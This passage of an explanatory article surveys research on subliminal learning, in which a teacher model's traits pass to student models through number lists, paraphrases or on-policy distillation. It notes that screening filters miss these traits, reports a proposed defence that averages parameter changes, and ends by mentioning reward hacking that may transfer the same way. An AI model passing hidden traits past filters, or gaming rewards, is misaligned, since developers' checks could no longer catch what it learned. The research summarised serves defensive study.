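where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about.

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the output on number prompts is $w_1+w_2$, and the preference for cats increases with $w_2$ and doesn't depend on $w_1$. Raising the teacher's $w_2$ by 0.2 raises its number output by 0.2. The student is trained only on the number output, and gradient descent matches the increase by raising both parameters by 0.1, so the student's preference for cats rises too. If the number output were $w_1-w_2$ instead, the student would match the same increase by raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$, and its preference for cats would fall.

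The argument applies to small changes and doesn't establish how strong the transfer will be. A real student is also trained on sampled text, over many steps.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the numbers carry a hidden meaning. For instance, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken any meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. The more likely explanation is therefore that teacher and student share accidental connections.

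**How fragile the effect is.** Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on details of the training. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction,

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$A$ and $B$ are the matrices being trained, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Training all the parameters eliminated the effect. At rank 32, leaving out the system prompt that the student had seen during training reduced the rate to 12.9%.

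In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small language model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. The two groups' models and settings differ, which may explain the conflict. Results also conflict for Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning, but Hadley and Gultepe's student models chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

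Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must start as the same model. They trained many students on number lists and compared each with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control to choose the teacher's animal, and how much that probability rose in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
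|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance. Transfer therefore does not require the teacher and student to share a starting model, but sharing one makes it much stronger. Using an unrelated teacher should reduce the risk without removing it. Developers often train a student on the output of an earlier copy of itself, which is the riskiest case.

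In the Pythia models, much of the preference passed through the frequencies of the numbers alone. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one drawn at the teacher's frequencies, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A frequency is a property of the whole dataset, so a filter that checks each list separately would find nothing wrong.

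Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to the student through faithful paraphrases, even though two model judges and a keyword filter screened the text. The effect was strong for only two of the five preferences tested. So having a model paraphrase the data is not a sure remedy, because that model may pass on its own traits.

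In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so a developer has no teacher-written text to filter. Tang and colleagues used this method on passages of ordinary text, with a teacher that preferred a particular animal. They screened both the passages and the students' continuations for the animal and related words, but the preference still passed to the students. Using a few hundred different passages repeatedly produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000.

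Developers may have more success examining how a whole dataset changes a model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes averaging the parameter changes produced by training on many datasets written by the same teacher. If each dataset teaches a different task, the changes specific to each task should largely cancel out, while a trait present in every dataset remains. For example, if the task-specific part of each change is ten times as large as the trait and points in a random direction, averaging over 100 datasets makes the two equally large. The method relies on the trait appearing more consistently than any skill the datasets share.

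These experiments mostly transfer harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. Reward hacking may transfer this way too. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained several models on honest solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, and hacking increased most in GPT-4o-mini itself, as expected from subliminal learning. But the solutions included explicit reasoning about the tests, so the experiment can't show whether the increase came from a hidden signal or from that visible reasoning.
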